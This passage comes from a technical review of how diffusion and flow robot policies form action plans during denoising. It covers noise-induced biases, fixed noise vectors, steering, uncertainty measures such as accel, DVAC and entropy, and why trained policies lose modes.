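These figures are slightly high because averaging over 120 combinations cancels whatever is specific to one scene. For single plans in LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, the match was 0.88 for π0.5 and 0.89 for GR00T N1.7. A separate measure compared the pushes that the same noise gave in two different scenes. Their agreement was 0.87 and 0.95 for versions of GR00T N1.7 trained on two sets of robot recordings.

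A push can have a consistent direction but a small effect. In LIBERO, the constant push made up 77% of the variation that noise caused in π0.5's plans, 29% in GR00T N1.7's, and only 4% to 5% in those of the two other GR00T versions. Each trained policy therefore has to be measured to find how much of a plan's lean comes from this push.

Changing the starting noise can also change how often the robot succeeds. Lee and colleagues subtracted the average from the starting noise without changing the network. Over 2,000 LIBERO episodes, π0.5's success rate rose from 93.8% to 96.7%. Removing the same amount of noise in other ways never brought it above 94.6%. They also trained the network further to give similar estimates for a noise sample and its reverse. Together, the subtraction and the training raised success on a physical robot from 40% to 68% over 50 trials. Before these changes, the arm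 often moved down too far, pressed into an object and stopped.

An early lean to the left in an unfinished plan may be left over from the starting noise. One check is to run the same noise in unrelated scenes. If those plans also lean left, the lean is weak evidence about this scene. Another check is to reverse the noise and generate the plan again. If the lean remains, it probably comes from the scene or the instruction.

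Neither check is conclusive near a fork. The theory does not cover plans whose average movement has two separate modes, which is the situation in front of the box. There, a small push can switch the plan from one side to the other, a change much larger than the push.

### One noise vector for a whole task

Because each plan normally starts from fresh noise, the pushes in successive plans partly cancel. Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, removed this cancellation by starting every plan in a run from the same noise vector. They tried many vectors, kept the one with the best results, and tested it on new episodes. The network stayed unchanged. The best vector beat fresh noise on 46 of 51 tasks, including four on physical robots:

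| Task on a physical robot | Success with fresh noise | Success with the best fixed vector | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up a block | 80% | 98% | 50 |
| Assembling a piston | 60% | 88% | 25 |
| Picking up a banana | 50% | 68% | 50 |
| Pushing a cup | 40% | 100% | 10 |

In simulation, success rose most in putting an eggplant in a sink, from 21% to 100%. Only 2.5% of 200 random vectors beat fresh noise in a task where the noise had 28 numbers, but more than half did in a LIBERO task with π0, where the noise had 1,600.

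The search on the block task also found a vector with which the robot succeeded in only 2 of 50 attempts. The network and the task were the same as in the 98% case, so the difference came from the noise. In another task, where a simulated arm must get past three rows of obstacles, 300 fixed vectors produced a wide range of routes, including one not in the demonstrations.

A good vector probably works partly as a well-chosen constant push of the kind that Lee and colleagues describe. But when Patil and colleagues limited the search to vectors with the same values at every timestep, the results were worse, so the way the noise varies over the plan also matters. They leave a full explanation to future work.

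### Pushing a plan that is already under way

Another way to intervene is to add noise to a finished output and generate again from there, as in Li and Chen's test. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) applies this test to an expert's plans in a simulated task where an arm reaches for a lever in a cluttered engine room. The diffusion policy returns a plan close to the expert's when only a little noise is added, but sometimes heads in a different direction when it starts from pure noise. A lightly noised plan therefore still carries the expert's choice of direction, and enough added noise can erase it.

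Wang and Kantor blend the expert's plans with the policy's own by partly noising the expert's plans and having the policy denoise them. Unlike a plain average of the two, the result is usually something the policy has learned to do.

A more forceful method changes the network's calculations at every denoising step. Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies*, developed it for cases where changing the noise barely helps. In one scene, the instruction specified the butter at the front, but the policy went for a different object with all 32 draws of starting noise that they tried.

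Their method, contrastive direction steering, first learns 64 small changes to the network's internal representation of the plan. Training favours changes that have the same effect in every scene and different effects from one another. The researchers then measure how each change moves the robot's gripper. While the robot runs, a person or another model supplies a target position, and the method picks the combination of changes that moves the predicted gripper position towards it. The policy's weights stay the same. With this steering, the robot picked up the right object in the butter scene with 26 of the 32 draws.

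Why does a push along the way work better than new starting noise? Let $\Psi_s$ describe how far the finished plan moves when the sample at denoising time $s$ moves slightly. A small change $\delta$ in the starting noise and a small change $\Delta v_s$ in the velocity then move the finished plan by

$$\Delta x_1 = \Psi_0\,\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta x_1 = \int_0^1 \Psi_s\,\Delta v_s\,ds$$

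A change to the starting noise can be lost during the process, because the policy pulls most samples towards the same familiar movement. Near $s = 1$, little of the process remains, so $\Psi_s$ is close to the identity and a change to the unfinished plan appears almost unaltered in the final plan.

Gökmen and colleagues estimate that in π0.5, a change of 1 in the noise moves the plan by about 0.001 per number on average. Lee and colleagues measured a strong push in the same model. Both results can be true, because noise can have very little effect in most directions and still push the arm noticeably in one or two. The average covers all 320 numbers in the network's output, but only 70 of them are robot commands. The other 250 are padding, where noise probably has almost no effect. The average is also geometric, so a few strong directions hardly raise it.

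Steering raised success from 5.3% to 20.6% on 62 simulated tasks that π0.5 usually fails, while random changes of the same size did not improve success. On a physical arm, steering raised the score from 32% to 79%, counting partial successes as half, although the person scoring the trials knew which method was in use. When only the wording of the instruction changed, a case the policy already handled well, steering lowered success from 96.4% to 84.1%.

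These results are weak evidence about whether the early plan already contains the choice of object, because the method pushes the plan at every step. In a small two-dimensional example, most of the movement towards the new target came in the last quarter of denoising, so a late push can override whatever the early plan contained.

These results also do not show that the policy already represented the butter as an alternative. Gökmen and colleagues prove that steering cannot produce a plan to which the policy gives zero probability, but this limit is weak in practice. For π0.5, steering typically changed a plan's probability density by a factor of around $e^{1675}$, so the steered plans were possible before only in a formal sense.

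In one comparison, a simple controller moved the gripper in a straight line to within 8 cm of the right object or place and then handed control back to the policy. This alone raised success on the 62 tasks from 5.3% to 16.7%. If the policy's target were fixed, the arm should have gone back to the original object. In at least some cases it instead picked up whatever was now near the gripper, so the gripper's position helps determine which object the policy picks up next. But most attempts still failed, and success rates don't show how many failed because the arm went back to the original object.

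### Scoring a plan before it is finished

If an unfinished plan carries information about the result, it should be possible to score it. *DIA* (Sohal, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) scores unfinished plans to improve diffusion policies by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards for its results. DPPO, a standard method in this area, calculates how much better or worse than expected a finished plan turned out, then gives all the denoising steps behind it the same credit, apart from a fixed weighting by position. A step that determined whether the plan went left or right therefore gets no more credit than a neighbouring step that changed almost nothing.

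DIA trains a second network to estimate the value of an intermediate sample:

$$V(x_s, s, o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(o, x_1) \mid x_s\,\big]$$

Here $Q(o, x_1)$ is the expected total reward after the robot executes plan $x_1$ in situation $o$. The value of an unfinished plan is the average of $Q$ over all the ways denoising might continue. If the reward were 1 for passing the box on the right and 0 for passing it on the left, the value would equal the committor for the right side.

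Each step then gets credit for the change in value it causes. A step that raises the chance of going right from 65% to 88% would get a credit of 0.23. The credits for all the steps add up to the value of the finished plan minus the value of the starting noise. DIA combines this credit with the ordinary kind.

In simulation, the largest gains came in long tasks. In one kitchen task, DIA completed a sequence of four subtasks in 69% of episodes, although no demonstration contained the full sequence. DPPO and the original policy never completed it. In a two-armed transport task, both methods succeeded about 90% of the time, but DIA's median time was 21% shorter.

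Better results after training do not measure how accurate the value estimate was at each denoising time. With a random sampler like the one in DIA, even a perfect estimate is limited in theory, because it starts close to the scene average and can distinguish left from right only once the modes begin to separate. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise already has a definite value, which is why searching for a good noise vector can work.

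Fine-tuning of this kind also trains the policy on a reward, which can include a term for the cup, whereas the imitation formula has none. A policy that puts together a sequence nobody demonstrated is a better candidate for having an aim than one that reproduces familiar movements. Researchers would still need to intervene to show that it has an aim, for example by undoing a subtask halfway through the task to see whether the robot repeats it.

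Hume, a vision-language-action model from 2025, uses such scores while the robot is running. Lee and colleagues describe it as evaluating several partly denoised candidates and finishing only the selected ones. With five candidates per decision, it succeeded in 98.6% of LIBERO episodes. Lee and colleagues' corrected version of π0.5 reached the same figure with a single candidate, so the success rate alone doesn't prove that the early scores caused Hume's success. A direct test would also finish the rejected candidates, starting from several denoising times, and check how often they turned out worse.

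Other methods check drafts against explicit rules. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026) guide diffusion policies with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about order and time, such as "never touch the box" or "open the drawer before reaching inside". These policies generate only actions, so a separate world model has to predict the consequences, which the method checks against the rules during denoising.

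Such a check can go wrong if it treats an early clean-action estimate as the plan the robot will follow. In front of the box, a collision check would reject the early average of the left and right routes, even though every plan that could follow from it is safe. Averaging can also hide unsafe plans. If half of the possible plans pass too far to the left of a narrow gap and half too far to the right, their average goes through the gap. DIA's value avoids both mistakes in principle, because it averages the results of the finished plans rather than the plans themselves. A rule checker could do the same by finishing several continuations from each draft, though this would take more computation.

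### Indifference, disturbance or aim

If the starting noise alone determines whether the arm goes left or right, the policy may be indifferent between the two routes because both lead to the cup. In that case, changing the noise should change the route but not the success rate.

In the navigation test, shifting the noise raised the share of runs that took route 1 from 20% to 62% or lowered it to 3%, but 96% to 99% of runs still reached the goal, compared with 94% under ordinary noise. By Ward and colleagues' definition, the choice between such routes is not intended, though reaching the goal may be.

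In the block task, one noise vector gives 98% success and another 4%, so the policy is not choosing between equally good plans. The bad vector acts as a disturbance. The policy gets a new observation before each plan, and if it strongly pursued the block, it should use that observation to correct for a disturbance that is always the same. Its failure to do so counts against a robust aim. How much it counts depends on how the robot missed, which can't be determined from a success rate. A gripper that closes one centimetre to the side of the block every time is still going for the block in some sense, unlike one that wanders off.

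Sometimes the noise determines the outcome and not just the route. In one of Ma and colleagues' tasks, the robot can pick up either the left or the right cup. In each demonstration, the person presumably meant to take the cup they took. A policy trained on all the demonstrations reproduces the mixture of choices and may have no preference between the cups. But once the noise has determined that the robot will take the left cup, the rest of the run could still be directed at that cup, even though the choice was random.

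The experimenter can again move the object, this time holding the noise fixed. If the new plan follows the left cup, the noise determined which object the robot goes for and not just how it moves. The experimenter can also leave the cups alone and draw new noise once the arm has set off. If the arm still goes left, the choice no longer depends on the original noise, but this doesn't show whether the robot is going for the cup or for the place where it stands.

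## What bends and fluctuations along the path show

Changing the noise or pushing a plan off course takes extra runs of the policy, but an ordinary run already produces a velocity and a clean-action estimate at every denoising step. Several groups have studied how much these change as the plan forms. If the estimate for part of the plan keeps changing, that part is still open. In a flow policy the starting noise fixes the outcome, so "open" only means that the unfinished plan is still compatible with several finished ones.

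### Why a path bends

Rao and colleagues call their measure denoising acceleration, or accel. It is based on the relation that the velocity $v(s)$ equals the distance from the sample $x(s)$ to the clean-action estimate $m(s)$, divided by the remaining time $1-s$.

Suppose the estimate doesn't move. As the sample approaches it, the remaining distance and the remaining time shrink in the same proportion, so the velocity stays constant and the path is a straight line. If the estimate does move, the velocity changes at the rate

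$$v'(s) = \frac{m'(s) - v(s)}{1-s} + \frac{m(s)-x(s)}{(1-s)^2} = \frac{m'(s)}{1-s}$$

The last fraction before the second equals sign is $v(s)/(1-s)$, so the sample's own motion cancels out and the path accelerates only when the estimate changes.

A real policy takes a limited number of steps, with velocities $v_0, v_1, v_2$ and so on. For the first $p$ steps,

$$\mathrm{accel}_p = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{p-1} \|v_t - v_{t-1}\|}{\frac{1}{p}\sum_{t=0}^{p-1}\|v_t\|}$$

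The numerator adds up the changes in velocity, and the denominator is the average speed. The sum includes changes in speed along a straight line as well as changes in direction.

Take the arm in front of the box again, with left (−1) and right (+1) equally likely. An exact network that starts from a noise value of 0.5 and takes four steps goes through these values:

| Denoising time $s$ | Sample | Clean-action estimate | Velocity |
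|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.17 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 2.30 |

The velocity changes by 0.22, then 0.76, then 1.82, for a total of 2.80. Dividing that total by the average speed of 0.89 gives an accel of about 3.1. If every demonstration had passed on the right, the estimate would have been +1 at every step, the velocity would have stayed at 0.50, and accel would have been zero.

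The last change makes up about two thirds of the total, although the estimate moved only slightly further in that step than in the one before (0.46 against 0.38). The change is larger mainly because the movement is divided by the remaining time, which had halved.

### Agreement with the spread of many plans

To see whether accel tracks real uncertainty, Rao and colleagues stopped at each decision in a run, held the observation fixed and drew many plans from new noise. They measured spread as the distance between the two plans furthest apart. They computed the rank correlation between accel and spread, which is 1 if ranking the decisions by either measure gives the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

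They did this for 12 pairings of a model with a set of tasks, using four robot policies and one small toy network. Over the full path, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. When they used only the best-performing early part of the path, it ranged from 0.59 to 0.84. The results for π0.5 cover almost the whole range:

| Tasks | Full path | Best early part | Steps in that part |
|---|---|---|---|
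| D3IL (steering past six obstacles) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 9 of 10 |
| LIBERO (household tasks) | 0.54 | 0.79 | 5 of 10 |
| RoboCasa (varied kitchens) | 0.38 | 0.68 | 3 of 10 |

The figures for the best part are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same data. But stopping early helped in 10 of the 12 pairings. When they reran π0.5 on LIBERO with 4 to 20 denoising steps, the correlation always peaked about 40% of the way along, at 0.76 to 0.79.

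In the obstacle task, the link between accel and modes is easy to see. Plans generated from different noise samples stayed close together where accel was low and spread out along different routes between the obstacles where it was high.

A single path can still show none of the spread in the demonstrations. Suppose a plan consists of a height, which is the same in every demonstration, and a sideways position, which follows a bell curve around the middle. If the sideways noise falls exactly in the middle, the sample moves straight to the right height and accel is zero, however widely the sideways positions vary. In practice the noise never falls exactly there, but noise close to the middle gives only a small bend. Accel is therefore more reliable over many decisions, each with fresh noise, than for a single one.

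### Why the last steps can weaken the signal

Leaving out half of the path improves the measurement because the end of the path bends sharply even when uncertainty is very low.

Rao and colleagues work this out exactly for plans that follow a bell curve around zero. With no spread at all, the sample arrives at full speed. With any spread, however small, it has to brake almost to a stop just before the end. Their formulas give these values of accel for very small denoising steps:

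| Standard deviation of the plans | Accel, full path | Accel, first half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.02 | 0.00015 |
| 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.015 |

Increasing the spread tenfold raises accel by only 20% over the full path, but a hundredfold over the first half. A rank correlation depends only on order, so a 20% difference would be enough if the network were exact. In a trained network, small errors can easily reverse the order.

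A policy with ten steps computes its last velocity at $s = 0.9$ and so skips some of the braking. Even so, Rao and colleagues report that the last change in velocity can be ten times as large as those in the middle but much less closely related to the spread. Part of that last change is numerical error from taking large steps where the velocity changes fast. At the very beginning, one or two small changes are hard to tell apart from the network's own errors.

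Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GeoAAC*, found the same pattern in GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of NVIDIA's model. They drew 32 plans for each of 200 observations from LIBERO. The changes in velocity grew towards the end of denoising, while their correlation with the spread fell after the middle steps. Their method therefore multiplies each change by a weight proportional to $s(1-s)^2$, which is largest a third of the way along. The weighted measure matched the spread better.

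Late steps are useful for other measures. In *Adaptive Action Horizon Selection via Flow-Field Uncertainty*, Ben-Ami, Netzer and colleagues (2026) estimated the remaining spread in π0.5 from the covariance formula, which uses how the velocity varies around a single sample. This estimate agreed best with the variety of resampled plans at $s = 0.9$, where the correlation over the course of a task was 0.88. That figure isn't directly comparable with those for accel, which rank individual decisions. The covariance formula scales late readings down by a factor of $(1-s)^2$, whereas accel divides by the remaining time, which probably explains why late steps help the covariance estimate but hurt accel.

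### One arm without its camera

A plan for a two-armed robot contains separate numbers for each arm, so accel can be computed for each arm on its own. Rao and colleagues did this on a physical robot that sorts medical supplies using a fine-tuned π0.5. Partway through a run, an operator covered the camera on the left wrist. Accel for the left arm rose from 0.057 to an average of 0.095 over the rest of the run, while accel for the right arm barely changed. The left arm largely stalled, and the right arm kept working. Covering the right camera in another run produced the same pattern with the arms reversed.

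The left arm's movements probably became harder to determine without a close-up view, which the right arm still had. But the evidence is one run for each side, and the stall complicates it. An arm stuck in one place soon produces observations that are rare in the demonstrations, which could keep accel high even if the missing view only started the problem. In either case, the signal located the trouble in one arm's commands but did not show which item that arm had been reaching for.

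### Deciding how much of a plan to execute

The most common practical use of these signals is to decide when a robot should look again. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Tells When to Replan*, measure how much the clean-action estimate fluctuates near the end of denoising. Their method, DVAC, is closely related to accel, because consecutive estimates and velocities obey

$$m_{t+1} - m_t = (1 - s_{t+1})\,(v_{t+1} - v_t)$$

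Working with the estimate thus removes the division by the remaining time that inflates late changes in accel.

DVAC gives each future command its own score. For command $k$, it takes the estimates $m_{t,k}$ from the last $L$ denoising steps, usually five, and computes their variance around their mean $\bar m_k$:

$$V_k = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t}\big\|m_{t,k} - \bar m_k\big\|^2$$

The method then compares each score with a threshold, which is the average score over all commands in the last five plans plus two standard deviations. The robot executes the commands before the first one whose score exceeds the threshold, then observes and plans again. It always executes at least one command, and if no score exceeds the threshold, it executes the whole plan.

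The threshold adapts to recent plans, so the executed length measures how unsettled a plan is relative to the ones before it. A policy that stayed equally unsettled for several plans in a row would soon stop crossing the threshold.

Compared with always executing five commands, DVAC raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO from 94.75% to 98.00% and cut the average number of replans per episode by 43%, from 32.6 to 18.6. Over 400 episodes, DVAC succeeded in 21 where the fixed length failed and failed in 8 where the fixed length succeeded.

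Much of this gain may come from executing more commands on average, since always executing seven already gave 97.0%. Results for fixed lengths also vary unevenly, with 94.5% for six and 95.5% for eight, so differences of a point or two mean little. The starting point was also unusually low. Chen and colleagues measured 97.1% for π0.5 with a fixed length of five, and Ben-Ami and colleagues measured 97.4% with a fixed length of ten. Each group's adaptive method reached 98.0%, the same as DVAC.

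The gains on other models were smaller. Success rose from 95.0% to 95.8% for one and from 93.3% to 93.8% for another, equivalent to two or three episodes in 400. For π0, DVAC's standard settings led to fewer replans than always executing 25 commands, but success was lower, at 63.7% compared with 67.5%.

Feng and colleagues also tested three tasks on a physical robot, with 30 trials of each. DVAC beat a fixed length of 15 by only two or three trials per task, but it replanned about half as often. A fixed length of 40 did much worse. On the task of placing a cube in a bowl, the robot succeeded in 53% of trials with a fixed length of 40 and 87% with DVAC, though it replanned only slightly more often with DVAC (12.5 times, up from 9.4). This suggests that when the robot replans matters as well as how often, although a fixed length of about 30 would have made a closer comparison.

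The timing follows the physical task to some extent. Feng and colleagues had an AI model label each moment in 40 LIBERO runs as either moving through free space or operating, which includes grasping, placing and pressing. The median variance was higher while the robot was operating in all four groups of tasks. But the correlation between the label and the executed length was about −0.27, so the distinction accounts for only around 7% of the variation in length. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their weighted measure. On average, the robot executed 7.8 of 16 planned commands when placing or releasing an object, 9.6 when carrying one and 10.5 when turning one.

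The estimate can also be stable when the plan is bad. In one episode that DVAC lost, the variance stayed low as the gripper approached an object, so the robot executed a long stretch of its plan without looking again and missed the grasp. Feng and colleagues prove that the variance bounds one kind of error, the difference between the plan and what the same network would have produced with very small denoising steps, but their proof doesn't cover whether the network's movement suits the task.

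### Asking a person for help

He, Cao and Ciocarlie (2025), in *Uncertainty Comes for Free*, used a diffusion policy's predictions to decide when a robot should ask a human operator to take over. The method samples many poses near the gripper's current pose and has the network predict the noise for each. The predictions form a field of arrows, which a statistical model sorts into groups. The uncertainty score combines how much the groups differ in direction with how much the arrows vary within each group. The robot asks for help when the score is higher than those of 95% of held-out examples.

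He and colleagues deliberately created three different difficulties in simulation and counted how many steps of human control the robot needed to succeed every time:

| Task | Source of difficulty | Success without help | Human steps needed | Length of the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting an object | Shapes absent from the training data | 0% | 16.9 | 76.6 steps |
| Stacking cups | Cameras do not show the alignment clearly | 0% | 5.4 | 147.8 steps |
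| Opening a drawer | Three drawers and no instruction about which | 100%, if any drawer counts | 8.0 | 114.8 steps |

In each task, the best competing method needed 1.8 to 4 times as many human steps. The score picked out sensible moments, such as when the robot was close to the unfamiliar object, when it was aligning the cups, and just before it had to head for one drawer.

The drawer task is the most informative about intent. The demonstrations covered the three drawers equally, but in 100 runs without help the robot opened the bottom drawer 85 times, the middle one 15 times and the top one never. When an operator guided it towards the top drawer, it completed the job by itself. He and colleagues point out that the score is high at such a moment simply because the policy has more than one option, and that the policy need not be uncertain, since it can carry out all of them.

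They found something similar on a physical robot that had learned to push a cup to any of three places. The robot moved to the side of the cup and asked for help. The operator chose one of the places by putting the gripper in a position that clearly suited it. The policy's plan then settled on the operator's choice, the score dropped, and the robot finished the push.

### Choice, precision or an unfamiliar scene

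He and colleagues say their method cannot identify which difficulty caused a high score. Accel cannot do this either. When the spread of plans is small, accel depends on the overall size and shape of the spread, so it has the same value for one broad group of plans as for two narrow groups with the same covariance.

This makes the rise in variance near contact hard to interpret. Feng and colleagues associate it with movements that need precision. But plots by Rao and colleagues showed that π0.5 also has to choose near contact whether and when to close its gripper. Either the need for precision or this choice would make the estimate fluctuate.

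Unfamiliar scenes raise the signals too. Ben-Ami and colleagues moved the objects in ten LIBERO tasks progressively further from their usual positions. Their uncertainty estimate rose with every shift, most clearly at $s = 0.5$, while success fell from 99.6% in the usual positions to 10.2% at the largest shift. The theory of accel doesn't cover this case, because it describes how plans vary in the training data, which contain no such scenes. Checking the output of the covariance formula could help here. For an exact network, the formula always gives a symmetric table with no negative variances, so an asymmetric table or a negative variance from a trained network reflects the network's errors rather than a real spread of plans.

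Comparing two kinds of spread can separate a choice between settled plans from a plan that is vague. The total spread for a scene splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_1) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x_1 \mid x_s)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[x_1 \mid x_s]\big)$$

The first part is the average spread around a single path at time $s$, and the second is how much the estimates differ between paths. In front of the box, the total variance is 1. By $s = 0.9$, almost no spread remains around any single path, because each clearly leads to the left or to the right.

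Ben-Ami and colleagues saw this contrast when π0.5 had to put two moka pots on a stove and could start with either. Resampled plans varied much more than in other tasks, but the spread around the selected plan was only slightly higher. Replanning based on that spread took 15% fewer decisions, with the same 75% success rate. So the variety in this task came largely from having several workable plans, and replanning more often did not improve the success rate.

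Even after identifying the cause of a bend, an observer can't tell from its size where the plan is going. If the noise in the four-step example is −0.5 instead of 0.5, every velocity changes sign and the arm passes on the left. Accel is still 3.1 and the variance of the estimates is unchanged, so the observer has to look at the estimate itself to know which side the arm will pass on.

A steady estimate is no better as evidence that the policy has the right aim. Rao and colleagues report a kitchen task in which the robot was supposed to turn off a burner but turned on a different one, and accel stayed low throughout. The policy had a settled plan for the wrong burner. Low accel also cannot distinguish a policy that follows the cup from one that repeats a memorised reach, because each has a single plan for the scene and could still have a single plan if someone moved the cup.

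## What many plans for the same scene show

Resampling means completing many plans for the same scene, each from new starting noise. It shows where the policy's other plans would go, which a single denoising path does not, and it requires no access to the network's internals.

Most of the 900 numbers in a π0 plan are hard to interpret one by one. It is easier to convert the motor commands into the path of the gripper and sort the plans by where that path goes. In front of the box, the natural groups are left and right. If a share $p_k$ of the plans falls in group $k$, the entropy of the shares, in bits, is

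$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Entropy is zero if every plan falls in one group. With two groups, it reaches its maximum of one bit when they are equal. For 32 plans in which the hand passes the box at −1 (left) or +1 (right), three possible results are:

| Left / right | Entropy | Variance of the sideways position |
|---|---|---|
| 16 / 16 | 1 bit | 1.00 |
| 28 / 4 | 0.54 bits | 0.44 |
| 32 / 0 | 0 bits | 0 |

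Thirty-two plans give only a rough estimate of the true share of plans that go each way. If 28 go left and 4 go right, the 95% confidence interval for the right-going share runs from about 4% to 29%. Even if all 32 go left, the policy may still produce some plans that go right. A mode with a 9% share would be absent from one in twenty sets of 32 plans, and a mode with a 2% share from about half of them.

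The result also depends on how the experimenter groups the plans. If all 32 plans lead to the same cup, 16 by each of two routes, the entropy is one bit for the route and zero for the target. The target entropy is more relevant to what the policy is aiming for, but a one-second plan may end before it is clear which object the gripper is approaching.

### Why variance misleads

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) use entropy as one of the two parts of FIPER, an alarm for failing robots. They argue that variance measures uncertainty poorly when several ways of acting are valid, because a policy can then produce very different plans and still carry out any of them.

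A policy with no clear route might produce 32 plans that pass anywhere between −1 and +1, including straight through the box. If we divide that range into eight cells and four plans fall in each, the variance is about 0.33 and the entropy is 3 bits. By variance, the 16/16 policy, which has two good routes, looks three times as uncertain as this policy, which will often hit the box, but entropy correctly ranks the policy with no clear route as more uncertain.

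FIPER's action-chunk entropy applies this idea to every future command. For each command, it divides the space around the gripper into cells and counts how many plans put the gripper in each one. If $p_{i,c}$ is the share of plans in cell $c$ at command $i$, the score for a plan of $n$ commands is

$$\mathrm{ACE} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_c p_{i,c}\log_2 p_{i,c}$$

Each cell's width is a fixed fraction of the range of movement in earlier successful runs. Römer and colleagues treat the commands separately because a histogram of whole paths would have far too many cells to fill with a practical number of plans.

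With this shortcut, if half the plans go left and half go right from the eleventh command of fifty onwards, the one-bit choice adds 40 bits to the total. The total would be the same if every plan jumped at random between the two sides at each command. Entropy also ignores distance, so two groups of plans 5 cm apart can score the same as two groups 50 cm apart. The score uses only the gripper's position, so it would miss a choice about when to close the gripper if the arm moved the same way in either case.

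### Do trained policies have several modes?

Comparing many plans for the same scene doesn't help if the trained policy has only one mode. Pan and colleagues looked for multiple modes in the cases where those modes seemed most likely. On 28 common benchmarks, they compared flow policies with regression policies, which can represent only a single plan, using the same network architectures for both. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, all of which required precise movements. If flow policies did well because they can represent several modes, regression should have done badly wherever the demonstrations offered a choice.

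The single cluster of plans in Push-T, mentioned earlier, was not an exception. They found the same at the start of a kitchen task that offers several possible first steps, and at the moment before an insertion in Tool-Hang, where the human demonstrators had paused for varying lengths of time. Executing the average of many plans did little harm in any of the three tasks:

| Task | One plan from random noise | Average of 64 plans | One plan from all-zero noise |
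|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Kitchen | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Tool-Hang | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The averaging test is weaker evidence than the clusters, because its scores cover whole runs. If a policy had two modes only for its first plan or two, a poor average plan might leave the robot slightly to one side, the next observation would make the policy more likely to choose that side, and the final score would hardly drop. The test rules out modes that matter through much of a run, but it could easily miss modes that last only a plan or two.

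The kitchen task also shows that a policy can vary across runs without having several plans for the same scene. Pan and colleagues ran each policy 1,000 times and recorded the order in which it completed the subtasks. The regression policy, which uses no noise, varied its order about as much as the flow policy did. Small differences in what it observed were enough to change that order. A robot that goes left in half of its runs may therefore have only one plan for each exact scene.

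Pan and colleagues think the likely cause is sparse data, since the demonstrations rarely show two actions for the same observation. A network can fit both left-going and right-going demonstrations by switching quickly between sides as the observation changes, without producing two different plans for any one observation.

### Modes that the demonstrations lack

A policy can lose only those alternatives that were present in its demonstrations. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) estimated how many modes several datasets contain by clustering the future movements that followed similar observations. On artificial tasks with 2, 4 and 16 known modes, the estimates were almost exactly right.

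The measured average was only 1.0 to 1.07 modes per state for Push-T, LIBERO and the Meta-World collection of simulated tasks, and up to 1.23 for the kitchen data. Such averages can hide rare states with more than one mode, since a dataset in which one state in fifty has two modes and the rest have one would average 1.02. Still, at most moments in these benchmarks the demonstrations show only one way to act, so a single cluster of plans is the correct result.

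The researchers also recorded demonstrations of a surgical robot grasping tissue in two ways. They estimated that these demonstrations had 2.3 modes over 30 commands. A regression policy averaged the two ways and never succeeded. Another policy lost one of them during training but still succeeded 85% of the time. So a policy can do well after losing a mode, as long as it doesn't average the modes.

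### How smooth networks lose modes

In the one-number example, the exact flow's finished plan jumps from −1 to +1 as the starting noise crosses zero, but a trained network's output can change only at a limited rate. If the output crosses the gap at a slope of 10, the 8% of noise draws that fall between −0.1 and 0.1 produce plans between the modes. At a slope of 2, 38% of draws do. If a network still produces plans on both sides, then the smoother it is, the more of its plans go into the box.

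Datres and colleagues prove a general limit. Let $L$ be the furthest that the finished plan can move per unit of change in the noise, and $\Delta$ the smallest gap between modes. The number of modes that each have a probability above $\tau$ is at most

$$1 + \left\lfloor \frac{2}{\tau}\left(|\Phi^{-1}(\tau)| + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\right)\frac{L}{\Delta}\right\rfloor$$

where $|\Phi^{-1}(\tau)|$ is the number of standard deviations from the mean beyond which a share $\tau$ of a bell curve lies. The limit is loose. For both sides of the box to have at least a quarter of the plans, it requires a slope of about 0.23, when the slope actually has to be about 1.5.

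The trade-off is easier to see in their navigation tasks, where the policy plans all 60 moves from one picture. In the two tasks with few routes, the flow policy's output switched sharply between routes as the noise changed, and the policy succeeded at least 99% of the time. In the two tasks with 16 routes, the output changed more gradually, and about half of the noise between draws that gave different routes led to invalid paths. The policy covered at least 15 of the 16 routes in these tasks but succeeded in only 47% and 41% of runs. A few resampled plans scattered between two clusters may therefore come from the network's smoothness rather than from a third way of acting.

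### Modes that disappear during training

A policy can lose a mode even when the training data isn't sparse. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of a diffusion policy on a version of Push-T in which turning the block clockwise or anticlockwise works equally well. They added mirror images of the demonstrations and put equal numbers of originals and mirror images in every training batch. Even so, the copies used their favoured direction in 97.6% of runs on average, and eight of the ten never used the other one. The favoured direction varied between copies, so neither direction was inherently easier.

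To check whether the denoising procedure was at fault, the researchers built an exact denoiser from the demonstrated plans for a single observation. They ran it on 256 noise samples and matched each output to the nearest demonstrated plan. The outputs matched 174 different plans, split about evenly between the two directions. With the same noise, the trained networks' outputs matched 2.6 plans on average, and three of the ten networks produced matches to only one. The procedure could therefore reproduce both directions in the demonstrations, so the loss came from the trained networks.

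The loss also appears in the clean-action estimate. At the noise level where the modes begin to separate, the researchers moved the sample from one mode's side to the other's. The exact estimate changed by 4.29, but the trained networks' estimates changed by only 0.24. An observer could watch the sample cross over while the predicted plan stayed almost the same.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the random pairing of plans and noise in training. Clockwise and anticlockwise plans often look alike once blended with noise, and the network has to learn from limited data exactly how to tell them apart. If it doesn't learn this well enough, a slight imbalance picked up in training can pull every sample to one side. Their remedy changes only the pairing, using an algorithm that matches plans to noise draws within each batch so that the distances between them are small overall.

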